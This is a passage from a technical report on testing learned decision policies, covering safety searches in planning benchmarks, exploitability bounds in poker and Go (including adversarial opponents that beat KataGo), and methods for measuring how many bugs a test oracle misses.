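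The same restriction can cause false alarms in the search for faults. Suppose avoiding a crash takes one departure when starting from the current state but two when starting from the next. With r = 1, the current state counts as safe and the next as unsafe, so the analysis reports the decision between them as a fault, even though a safe policy still exists after that decision. Only the unrestricted search can prove a fault in the original sense.

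### What Jain and colleagues found

They tested neural-network policies on puzzles, transport problems and control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Where they trained new policies, they chose the best-performing unsafe one, so the results don't show how often learned policies are unsafe.

Each version of the search for unsafe runs was executed 1,000 times per benchmark problem. Favouring outcomes closer to failure found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random, though neither approach found any in Blocksworld. The control tasks are deterministic, so there were no outcomes to choose between and all versions behaved identically.

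The second stage checked up to 1,000 states per problem, with limits of 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory per state. The search settled almost all of them in a fraction of a second. These results are much more encouraging than those for cost-optimality.

Restricting the search to one or two departures saved no time overall and confirmed far fewer bugs. The unrestricted search often succeeded quickly by finding a safe loop, but the restricted search can't use a loop that contains a departure, because repeating it exceeds any finite limit. The restricted search was usually much faster at ruling out its smaller set of alternatives, but ruling those out doesn't prove that the state is unsafe.

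That speed was more useful in the third stage, because proving a fault requires showing that no safe policy exists afterwards. The restricted search was faster on some runs and the unrestricted search on others. The unrestricted version of TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86 per cent of the unsafe runs, and almost always exactly one. The other 14 per cent could include both runs where no safe policy existed from the start and runs the search couldn't finish, so the 86 per cent isn't a measure of recall.

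### A better worst case for the safety search

TarjanSafe is fast on these benchmarks, but *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) proves that it can take exponential time. The paper's example consists of layers of states, with two routes through each layer and a link from the last layer back to the start. No state leads to failure, but TarjanSafe can't record any state as safe until it has finished examining the whole loop, so it explores the shared states again for every route. With 30 layers, the example has 62 states and more than a billion routes.

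One alternative is to work backwards from the failures. A state is unsafe if every action available there could lead to a state already known to be unsafe. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions. But Schmalz and Jain's test problems had up to 80 variables, and the program ran out of memory just listing the failure states. A version that stored sets of states more compactly also ran out of memory after a few steps backwards.

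Their new method, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and looks for unsafe states along its possible runs. If every action in a state could lead to a known unsafe state, iPI marks that state as unsafe too. It then changes the candidate to avoid the marked states and checks again. Each unsuccessful round marks at least one new state, so there can't be more rounds than states. The total time is at most proportional to

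b · m · n

where n is the number of states, m is the number of actions summed over all states, and b is the largest number of outcomes of any action. For the example with 30 layers, b · m · n = 2 × 62 × 62 = 7,688.

Schmalz and Jain compared iPI and TarjanSafe on larger versions of the earlier benchmarks, with a 15-minute limit. The two methods performed about equally well, and iPI decided almost all the states within a second. To expose TarjanSafe's weakness, Schmalz and Jain also created a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must fly past obstacles. When a safe policy existed, iPI's running time grew exponentially more slowly than TarjanSafe's as the problems got larger. When none existed, there was no significant difference.

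They thought that trying the learned policy's preferred actions first might help, but trying actions in the order the model lists them worked best. For a tester, iPI's main benefit is that it is less likely to leave states undecided when a problem has many loops. It doesn't change the definition of a bug, so the objections to the worst-case rule still apply.

### Closing in on the policy's own safety

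Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, work with probabilities instead. Their method calculates two estimates of the policy's probability of staying safe from each state. The optimistic estimate assumes that the policy makes the best possible choice wherever the tester hasn't yet checked its decision, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the worst. Thus

pessimistic estimate ≤ V^π(s) ≤ optimistic estimate

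These estimates bound the tested policy's own value, whereas L and U in the earlier sections bound the optimal value. Before the tester has checked any decisions, the optimistic estimate equals V*(s) because it assumes the best choice everywhere. The tester can therefore bound the gap by subtracting the current estimates from this first one. For example, if the first estimate was 0.99 and the current estimates are 0.30 and 0.60, the gap is between 0.39 and 0.69. This confirms a bug at a tolerance of 0.05, even though the tester has checked only part of the policy.

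The program chooses which decisions to check by calculating how much each one could matter. For each action available in a state, it finds the highest possible probability of staying safe after that action. The state's importance is the difference between the largest and smallest of these probabilities. If a state has two actions with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, its importance is 0.59. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.98, its importance is 0.01.

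The program looks up the policy's actions in the most important states, removes the other actions available there from the model and recalculates both estimates. If the policy chooses the action worth 0.40, the state's optimistic estimate falls to 0.40. This usually makes earlier decisions more important, since they determine whether the agent enters that state. The program repeats this until the two estimates are close in every state or the tester's budget runs out.

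Pranger and colleagues call this choice of tests optimal, but they prove only that the process ends, not that it needs the fewest possible checks. If the pessimistic estimate reaches the required level of safety, the policy is guaranteed to meet that level from the state, even if the tester hasn't checked all its decisions. If the optimistic estimate is below that level, the policy is guaranteed to fall short.

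The guarantee requires a complete model, with a finite number of states and the probability of every transition, and assumes that the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Jain and colleagues' method needs only the possible outcomes, and often examines a small part of a very large problem. The more detailed model lets Pranger and colleagues give a verdict for every state and measure how much risk the policy adds.

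### How much of the policy they had to check

In the first experiment, an agent crossed a seven-by-seven grid with slippery squares around a pool of lava. There were 196 states, because the agent could face in four directions on each square. The agent had to avoid the lava with certainty. The program looked up only 33 decisions, about 17 per cent of the total, and classified all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as failures. When it chose at random which decisions to look up, it needed nearly all of them.

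This policy had always started from the same state in training. A second policy, trained from random starting states, was safe wherever safety was possible.

The next experiment used policies designed to fly a drone safely between buildings in wind. The model had 25,517 states, and a policy had to have at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a collision and staying within the boundaries. At the three lowest of five noise levels, the policies met this requirement in every state where any policy could. At the fourth level, they failed in 15 states where some policy could have met it, and at the highest level they failed in 775 such states.

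Pranger and colleagues also ran random tests with a budget of 50,000 policy decisions. At the fourth noise level, an average of 613 tests failed, although only 15 states were avoidable failures. Even if every test had used one decision, allowing 50,000 tests, only about 29 would have started in those 15 states on average, assuming each starting state was equally likely. At least 95 per cent of the failed tests must therefore have started in states where the requirement was impossible to meet, or where the policy met it but failed the test by chance.

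The 95 per cent requirement doesn't measure how far the policy falls short of the best achievable probability, though. If the best achievable probability in a state is 0.94 and the policy achieves 0.10, the failure counts as unavoidable in this analysis because no policy reaches 0.95. Under most tolerances, the gap of 0.84 would count as a serious bug.

For the Atari game Skiing, which had about 2.2 million states, similar important states were grouped and 20 per cent of each group was tested. The whole group was marked unsafe if any test failed and safe otherwise. With an average of 25 states per group, sampling cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the running time from 127 minutes to 86.

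These verdicts are no longer proofs. Suppose the policy fails in one state of a group of 25, and the tester picks five at random to test. The tester has an 80 per cent chance of missing the bad state and calling the whole group safe. If they find it, they wrongly mark the 24 good states as unsafe. With three bad states in the group, the chance of missing all of them is still about 50 per cent. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that grouping can miss unsafe behaviour and works best if the policy behaves similarly in similar states.

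### Testing close to the point of no return

Testers often have a simulator but no model of the possible outcomes. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) uses a simulator to look for dangerous situations that the agent can still escape. The paper tests agents trained to play Super Mario Bros., in which Mario runs through a level of enemies and pits.

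A search program first tries sequences of actions, backtracking whenever Mario dies, until it finds one that completes the level. The boundary states are the points on the successful route where it had to backtrack. Mario can still survive from these states, but a wrong move appears to lead to certain death. The search repeats each action to allow for randomness, and it needs 22 repetitions for a 90 per cent chance of seeing an outcome that occurs one time in ten.

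To test an agent, the program replays the successful route up to a boundary state and lets the agent play the next 40 steps. The agent fails the test if Mario dies. Tappler and colleagues ran each test ten times. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10 per cent of the time, and the agent with the most available actions failed about 38 per cent of the time.

The tests don't calculate the best achievable chance of survival, but the successful route partly makes up for this, because its remaining actions lead from each boundary state to the end of the level. In a deterministic game, this would prove that every death in the tests was avoidable. The search used only running and jumping to the right, so all the agents could have made the same moves.

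If the game is random, the route may not always work either. Suppose the route survives from a boundary state in 90 per cent of replays and the agent survives in 62 per cent. If these rates are exact, the agent's survival rate is at least 28 percentage points below the best possible. The agent's 38 per cent failure rate alone doesn't give a lower bound on that gap.

Tappler and colleagues also used two larger sets of tests. One starts the agent slightly before or after each boundary state on the successful route, so the same argument applies. The other tries every combination of one or more actions just before the boundary. Those actions may make Mario's death unavoidable before the agent takes over, so a death in these tests isn't necessarily the agent's fault.

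A passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one, because an agent that survives 40 steps may already be about to fall into a pit. The search also stops at the first successful route, so the tests miss dangerous situations elsewhere in the level. The 10 per cent failure rate therefore doesn't show that the agent is close to optimal. It does support the conclusion that this agent was safer than the others in the situations tested, since all the agents faced the same boundary states.

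Tappler and colleagues also trained some agents with fewer rewards for progress but the same penalty for dying, so that the penalty would carry more weight. In all but one comparison after 20,000 training episodes, these agents died more often in the tests than those trained with the original rewards, possibly because they had learned the game less well.

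## Policies that face an opponent: bounding the worst case

In the tests so far, nothing in the environment was trying to defeat the agent. The value of a policy that plays poker or Go depends on its opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses, the strictest test is the best response, which is the opponent policy that does best against the tested one.

The value of the game is the average result that a player can guarantee against any opponent by playing optimally. A policy's exploitability is the average result of the best response to it, minus the game's value for the responding player.

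Suppose a policy for rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. Always playing rock breaks even, and always playing scissors loses 0.25 per round. No mix of the three moves can score higher than the best single move, so always playing paper is a best response. Since the game's value is 0, the policy's exploitability is 0.25.

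A player who chooses all three moves equally often can't lose on average to anyone, but would only break even against this policy. An optimal opponent can therefore fail to expose a policy's weaknesses. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from Leduc poker, a small card game, in which a nearly optimal opponent won only 30 per cent of what a best response could have won from a weak learned policy.

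### Exact values in smaller games

If the tested policy stays fixed, it becomes part of the opponent's environment, so finding the opponent's best response is an ordinary single-agent problem, and the value of that response is the problem's V*. In earlier sections the tester could measure the policy's value by running it, but here even the policy's worst-case value depends on that V*, which may take too much computation to find.

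The tester can measure exploitability without knowing the game's value by having the best response play in both seats and averaging its winnings. One seat's advantage is the other's disadvantage, so the two cancel in the average.

*NashDreamer* (2026), which presents a learning method for games with hidden information, computes the sum of these winnings exactly. The program reads the policy's action probabilities in every situation that a player can distinguish, then works backwards through the whole game tree. Where players move simultaneously, it hides each player's move from the other. Otherwise, a best-responding opponent in rock-paper-scissors would see the policy's move first and win 1 per round, four times the true exploitability.

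In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released exact calculations for five games that are large for this kind of work. Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues describe an exact calculation for it as barely feasible. With free bet sizes, it has about 10¹⁶⁰, so testers have to search for a good opponent instead.

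Any opponent that a search finds is a legal policy, so its average winnings can't exceed the best response's value. Subtracting the game's value from those winnings gives a lower bound on exploitability. As in single-agent testing, a failed search doesn't prove that the policy can't be exploited.

### Local best response in poker

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built such an opponent for hold'em with free bet sizes. Their method, local best response, keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 pairs of private cards a player can hold. After each action by the tested program, it updates these probabilities using the program's strategy. For example, if the program would raise twice as often with two aces as with two fours, a raise doubles the odds of aces relative to fours. The method then picks the action with the highest expected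 winnings, assuming that the program may fold immediately but otherwise both players only check or call for the rest of the hand.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs, including the second- and third-placed entries in a 2016 competition. The top three entries had finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Local best response won more than 3.18 big blinds per hand from every program tested, at 97.5 per cent confidence, whereas a program that folded every hand would have lost only 0.75.

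The amount won depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up the search. With 56 betting options from the first round, the search won 0.76 big blinds per hand from Slumbot, the competition's runner-up. When they limited it to checking or calling in the first two rounds, it won 3.76. A true best response can't do worse with more options, but a method that looks only one action ahead can bet too early. Testers should therefore try several settings and keep the highest bound, confirming it on fresh hands if the margins are small.

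Lisý and Bowling also describe the third-placed program, Act1, as the least exploitable in these experiments, although Slumbot had beaten it in direct play. The search won less from Act1, but comparing two lower bounds doesn't prove which program is more exploitable.

The best response to a program that always calls is known exactly. It waits until all the cards are out, then bets its whole stack of 200 big blinds if it is more likely than not to win. That happens in half of all hands, and it wins three quarters of those, so it earns about ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 big blinds per hand when it could bet from the start and 49 when it had to wait until the third round. It won nothing when it could only fold or call.

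A failed search for weaknesses can make an exploitable policy look nearly unexploitable. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that used full information about its cards but considered only four betting actions. Restricted to the same four actions, local best response lost 0.54 big blinds per hand to the program, and an exact best response would have won only 0.09. Local best response won 2.40 big blinds per hand once they allowed it other bet sizes.

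### Training an opponent

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a neural network trained to beat the tested policy. The network guides a tree search that can use the policy's action probabilities but not its hidden cards. Their method, called approximate best response, applies to almost any two-player zero-sum game.

The table compares the amounts found with exact values. Each figure is the sum of the winnings from both seats, which is twice the exploitability. The last three rows are for a larger poker game with restricted betting.

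| Game | Tested policy | Local best response | Trained opponent | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | random | – | 4.07 | 4.74 |
| Leduc poker | learned | – | 4.46 | 4.78 |
| Liar's Dice | learned | – | 1.53 | 1.58 |
| Larger poker game | always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Larger poker game | always calls | 2.31 | 1.61 | 2.33 |
| Larger poker game | random | 5.69 | 8.71 | 8.80 |

In the larger game, each method found less than 70 per cent of the exact value for a different policy. But the higher of the two bounds was always within about 1 per cent of the exact value, which is a good reason to run both methods.

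Training an opponent takes far more computing time than an exact calculation, where one is possible. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to train an opponent, while the exact calculation took 30 microseconds. Success in small games also doesn't guarantee success in large ones. In chess, their method beat an agent saved early in training but failed against versions trained for at least twice as long. Those versions were still beatable, since even with search the chess agent could beat the standard engine Stockfish only up to level 5. Timbers and colleagues think their trained opponent failed because it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

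### A superhuman Go program that lost to a weak opponent

KataGo, which learned by playing against itself, was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a fixed copy of it. The opponents could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

The first opponent exploited the computer scoring rules to win 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without the search it normally runs before each move. Wang and colleagues then added a simple rule to KataGo that blocked this trick, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second opponent against the protected version, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This opponent steers the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges, and it also beat the original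 KataGo at every level of search they tried.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The last row is based on only 50 games, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 84 per cent.

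The opponent that beat KataGo played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. In the games KataGo lost, its predicted chance of winning was typically over 99 per cent until shortly before the decisive capture, so a tester who used those predictions as a benchmark would have missed the problem.

KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). Shin received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points, and won the series 2–1 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Because of the handicap, his wins aren't evidence of how exploitable KataGo is in an even game.

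### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The old opponent's win rate against the new networks fell to almost zero at modest search settings. But Wang and colleagues trained that opponent further against the new networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was iterated training, in which they alternately trained an opponent to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the opponent, for nine rounds. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness might come from its convolutional network, which builds up a picture of the board from local patterns.

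| Repair | Visits per move | Newly trained opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| the same network, another opponent | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training, opponent from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Iterated training, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| the same pair | 4,096 | 4% |
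| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 network lost to the opponent in the first row through a new kind of mistake. The other opponents in the table won with variations of the original attack.

Iterated training produced a network that lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the opponents it had trained against, so tests against those opponents alone would have suggested that the repair had worked. A separately trained opponent won 81 per cent of games against the network at 512 search visits, using less than 5 per cent of the computing power spent to train it. That opponent won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, but this doesn't show that extra search solves the problem, because the opponent from the last round still won 42 per cent at 65,536.

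If the players take each colour equally often, though, the game's value is an even score, and a copy of the tested network would win half its games against the original. An opponent that wins 42 per cent therefore adds nothing to the lower bound on exploitability. Tseng and colleagues also judge the network by whether an opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't, and it fails by that standard.

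They also measure how much computing power it takes to train a winning opponent. Timbers and colleagues had recommended this kind of measure because a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. The repairs did increase the computing power that attacks needed. However, the amount used in a successful attack is only an upper limit on the minimum required, and a better training method might need less.

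Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the underlying cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. They suggest training methods that build up a varied set of opponents or aim directly at unexploitable play. However, in more than 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, methods designed along these lines failed to outperform generic learning algorithms on exact exploitability. Their games had hidden information and were far smaller than Go, so the result may not hold for Go.

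### Limits from the other side

Wins against known opponents and a low measured exploitability are evidence only about the opponents and searches the tester tried. A program can have both and still lose every game to an opponent nobody has trained yet. To rule that out, the tester needs an upper bound on how much the best response can win.

The tester can get such a bound by making the opponent's problem easier, as in the earlier section on optimistic bounds. In poker, the tester can let the opponent see the program's cards. Against the program that always calls, this opponent would bet its stack only when certain to win, and would earn about ½ × 200 = 100 big blinds per hand. The best response's true value of 50 then lies between the 49 that local best response won and this upper bound of 100. Against a more complicated program, even the easier problem may be too large to solve.

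Go has no hidden information to reveal, but no opponent can win more than 100 per cent of games. Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the best response wins between 97.3 and 100 per cent, apart from sampling error, so the tester knows the worst case almost exactly. Against the network from iterated training at 65,536 visits, a copy of the network would win 50 per cent, so the best response wins between 50 and 100 per cent.

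## Measuring what a test misses, and reporting it

Suppose a test oracle confirms 20 per cent of the tested states as bugs. The policy may have no other bugs, or it may have bugs in 80 per cent of the states, of which the oracle found a quarter. For an oracle that raises no false alarms,

flag rate = bug rate × recall

The flag rate is the share of tested states that the oracle flags as bugs, the bug rate is the share that are bugs, and recall is the share of bugs that the oracle flags. The tester sees only the flag rate, so a low flag rate may mean a good policy or a weak oracle.

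Planning papers often call the flag rate "recall". Steinmetz and colleagues do so, and Eisenhut and colleagues call it "oracle recall" in their work on metamorphic oracles. The flag rate is fine for comparing oracles on the same states, because the bug rate is then the same for all of them, and an oracle with twice the flag rate has twice the actual recall. But readers can't tell from the flag rate how many bugs the oracle missed.

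Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024) use the less misleading name "oracle coverage" in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*. Their oracle confirmed no bugs in a policy for Gripper, the ball-carrying benchmark, and they presume that the policy is optimal. A flag rate of zero can't establish that on its own, but the same oracle had confirmed 84.1 per cent of the test states as bugs in an earlier Gripper policy. This makes the presumption more plausible, because it shows that the oracle can find bugs in this benchmark when there are many.

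### Checking an oracle against the right answer

Recall is easy to calculate if some other method can identify every bug. Steinmetz and colleagues could do this for failures to reach the goal. In seven of their ten domains the agent can undo its actions, so every failure is a bug. For the other three, they wrote programs that decide whether a plan exists. The table compares these exact answers with the bugs their two-action lookahead confirmed. It leaves out Gripper, where the policy never failed, and Spanner, where none of its failures was a bug.

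| Domain | Failures that were bugs | Failures confirmed by lookahead | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 100% | 97.8% | 98% |
| Storage | 100% | 88.5% | 89% |
| Satellite | 100% | 88.2% | 88% |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 65.3% | 65% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 1.1% | 0.5% | about 45% |
| Scanalyzer | 100% | 40.7% | 41% |
| VisitAll | 100% | 19.8% | 20% |
| Floortile | 4.6% | 0.7% | about 15% |

Lookahead confirmed 19.8 per cent of the failures in VisitAll and only 0.5 per cent in MatchingBlocksworld. But nearly all the failures in MatchingBlocksworld were unavoidable, so lookahead's recall was more than twice as high there as in VisitAll.

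Recall for a single oracle and setting also varied from about 15 to 98 per cent across domains, so a tester can't assume that recall measured in one domain holds in another. The table also doesn't apply to wasted cost, for which Steinmetz and colleagues had no exact answers.

### Problems with a known optimum

Solved games provide exact answers for more complicated policies. A chess tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with up to a fixed number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which used tablebases to study human mistakes, points out that ordinary chess engines play strong moves but mostly don't guarantee their quality. At the time, a six-piece tablebase was manageable, but a seven-piece one took up more than a hundred terabytes.

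In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases for three and four pieces to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by playing against itself. They counted the errors of an intermediate and a strong version, each with and without the search that the program normally runs before a move. This separates the neural network's own mistakes from those that remain after search. Haque's thesis of the same title adds endgames with five pieces.

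A tester can use a tablebase to measure an oracle as well as a policy. The tester runs the oracle on endgame positions without giving it access to the table, then looks up which positions were really bugs. If the table shows 300 bugs and the oracle confirmed 120 of them, the oracle's recall on those positions is 40 per cent.

The choice of positions can greatly change the result. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs for Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The standard programs learned only from their own games, while the assisted programs also learned from the solver's moves.

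| Game and program | Moves matching the solver in the program's own games | Moves matching the solver from random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four, assisted | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9 × 10, standard | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9 × 10, assisted | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp 10 × 11, standard | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10 × 11, assisted | 100% | 82.9% |

On the larger Chomp board, the assisted program matched the solver on all 793 moves that Kong and colleagues could check in its own games. From random positions, it gave away a win in 6 of 35 cases. A tester who checked only the program's own games would have found no errors. The random samples are small, at 34 to 56 positions each, and the assisted program for the smaller board did better from random positions than in its own games.

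The Connect Four figures also depend on the objective. The solver ranks a quick win above a slow one, so a move can differ from the solver's choice and still win. If the tester cares only about winning, drawing or losing, the share of moves that worsen the result is smaller than the share that differ from the solver's choice.

### How far a search can fall short

When the exact optimum is known, a tester can also measure the slack in a pessimistic bound, which is normally hidden. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) studies small neural networks that play repeated games. In each round, both players choose between two actions, and there is a 90 per cent chance of another round. The agent knows the mix of possible opponents, such as one that always cooperates or one that copies the agent's last move, but not which one it is facing.

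The agent needs to remember only which opponents are still possible and what each would do next. There are finitely many such combinations, so value iteration finds the optimal value, and a similar calculation gives the exact value of any submitted policy. Crayton divides the policy's gap from the optimal value by that of the better of the two policies that always play the same action. The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one that matches this constant policy.

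The table gives the median over 20 games for several alternative policies that a tester might have used as a benchmark.

| Alternative policy | Median remaining gap |
|---|---|
| best well-known strategy | 0.615 |
| evolutionary search, 100 evaluations | 0.97 |
| evolutionary search, 1,000 evaluations | 0.82 |
| evolutionary search, 10,000 evaluations | 0.83 |

After the first 1,000 evaluations, ten times as much search brought no improvement. In the median game, the search had closed less than a fifth of the distance to the optimum, but a tester who didn't know the exact optimum might have concluded that it had come close. A policy with a remaining gap of 0.5 would have beaten both benchmarks in a typical game and passed as bug-free.

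The networks have only 1,218 weights and two actions, and another search method might do much better. The lesson about stalled searches probably applies more widely, but the size of the slack may not.

### Planting faults

A tester who can't compute the optimum can plant faults in a good policy and count how many an oracle finds. Crayton did this with optimal policies, changing the action in one situation so that the loss was at least a tenth of the constant policy's gap. A language model then received the network's weights and had to find the earliest wrong action and repair the network. It found the wrong action in 5 of 18 attempts and restored the optimal value in 4.

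In all four successful repairs, the model changed a single weight, while undoing the planted change would have required changing two. The repaired networks were optimal policies that differed from the original, so a checker that compared them with the original network would have rejected all four. The same problem can arise when planting a fault, because a changed action may be just as good as the old one. The tester should therefore measure the loss in value before counting the change as a fault.

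Testing an oracle only on isolated faults can also overstate how many faults it finds. If a tester changes one action of an optimal policy in a deterministic environment, a one-step lookahead from that state will always find the fault, because it tries the original action and then returns control to a policy that is optimal everywhere else. But the lookahead of Steinmetz and colleagues found only a fifth of the real failures in VisitAll. A fairer test would include wrong actions across whole groups of similar states, or policies trained with a faulty reward, and would report recall separately for small and large gaps.

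Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, give an unusually complete count of hits, misses and false alarms. Their recall figures don't apply to the oracles in this report because they test the programs that train policies, not finished policies, but the study shows what a tester can learn from labelled faults.

Their oracle uses control problems with a known solution. It generates 20 systems that a simple controller can bring to rest, each with a mathematical measure of energy that falls at every step under that controller. The program under test trains a controller for each system. The oracle starts each trained controller from 800 random states and checks whether the energy falls in the first step. It reports the program as faulty if too few controllers pass.

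Zhang and colleagues applied it to 56 faulty and 56 correct versions of three standard training programs, A2C, PPO and TD3. They planted 53 of the faults and took the other three from real bugs in the programs' history. They also asked three people to judge recorded runs of the trained policies.

| Judge | Faulty programs reported | Correct programs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Energy test, strict setting | 45 of 56 (80%) | 15 of 56 (27%) |
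| Energy test, looser setting | 34 of 56 (61%) | 0 of 56 |
| Human panel | 38 of 56 (68%) | 38 of 56 (68%) |

The strict setting required the energy to fall from all 800 states, and the looser one from 95 per cent of them. Both required at least three quarters of the controllers to pass. The people had a higher recall than the looser energy test, but they reported correct programs as faulty just as often as faulty ones, so overall their verdicts did not help tell the two apart. The rule for combining their judgements may explain much of this, because a program counted as faulty if any of its six recorded runs looked abnormal. If people independently judged each run of a correct program abnormal 17 per cent of the time, about 67 per cent of correct programs would be reported as faulty.

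All 15 false alarms at the strict setting came from TD3, where the oracle flagged every version as faulty, including the correct ones. Its perfect recall on TD3 therefore doesn't show that it can tell faulty versions from correct ones. The false-alarm rate is also less precise than the total of 56 correct programs suggests. Those programs were three originals plus copies with harmless instructions added, so the oracle was tested on only three different correct programs and failed on one of them. Zhang and colleagues tried 15 settings on the same programs, and a tester who picked the best of these should expect somewhat worse results on new programs.

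### Using several oracles to expose misses

If there is no exact answer, the tester can run several oracles on the same states and count every bug that at least one of them proves. This total is a lower bound on the number of bugs, so one oracle's count divided by the total is an upper bound on that oracle's recall.

In 2023, Eisenhut and colleagues compared 11 oracles in this way. Their strongest overall combined state comparisons, a short search, Aras and a planner.

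| Domain | Confirmed by the combined oracle | Confirmed by any oracle | Combined oracle's recall is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34.7% | 69.2% | 50% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 9.6% | 11.6% | 83% |
| Scanalyzer | 19.3% | 21.0% | 92% |
| VisitAll | 82.0% | 85.0% | 96% |
| Transport | 35.4% | 35.6% | 99% |
| Storage | 32.6% | 32.6% | 100% |

The best oracle overall missed at least half the bugs in Blocksworld, which was clear only from the other oracles' results. An upper bound of 100 per cent, as in Storage, shows only that no other oracle found more bugs, and all of them may have missed the same ones. There is some further evidence in Storage, because A* search, which gives the exact answer in every state it finishes, also confirmed 32.6 per cent.

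Sievers and colleagues combined the 2023 oracle with comparisons against policies saved during training. On 675 Blocksworld states from which the tested policy failed, the 2023 oracle alone confirmed 48.1 per cent as bugs and their extended policy comparison alone confirmed 35.4 per cent. Together they confirmed 75.0 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent if the two had found bugs independently. This may be because the methods tend to confirm bugs in different states or because they share their stored bounds.

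Every Blocksworld state has a plan, so all these failures were bugs and the combined oracle's 75.0 per cent is true recall. In Childsnack, the same oracle confirmed only 3.2 per cent of 2,493 failures as bugs. Without knowing how many of those states were dead ends, a reader can't tell whether it found nearly all the bugs or hardly any.

Both studies calculated their percentages only for states that every compared oracle had processed within the time limit. This makes the comparison between oracles fair, but it leaves out states that a slow oracle never reached. A report on a policy should keep those states in the total and count them as undecided.

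### Turning verdicts into a bug rate

Suppose a tester examines 1,000 states, confirms 180 as bugs, clears 500 and leaves 320 undecided. The bug rate in the sample is between 18 per cent, if none of the undecided states is a bug, and 50 per cent, if all of them are. The sample contains at most 500 bugs (the 180 confirmed plus the 320 undecided), so the test's recall on the sample is at least 36 per cent.

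If the tester drew the states at random from those that will arise when the policy is used, they can widen the range to allow for sampling error. At 95 per cent confidence, the bug rate in use is between about 15.6 and 53.1 per cent. Testing ten times as many states, 10,000, with the same proportions would narrow the range only slightly, to between 17.2 and 51.0 per cent, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the undecided states.

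Extra computing time is usually better used on a random selection of the undecided states. Suppose the tester picks 40 of the 320 and runs a much longer search for better plans and tighter bounds on each. The search confirms 10 bugs, clears 26 states and leaves 4 undecided, so between 25 and 35 per cent of the 40 are bugs. Applying those percentages to all 320 gives between 80 and 112 further bugs, and a bug rate in the original sample of 26 to 29 per cent. Examining only 40 states adds an error of 4 or 5 percentage points in either direction, but the range is still far narrower than before. The selection has to be random because results from the states that look easiest to decide wouldn't apply to the others.

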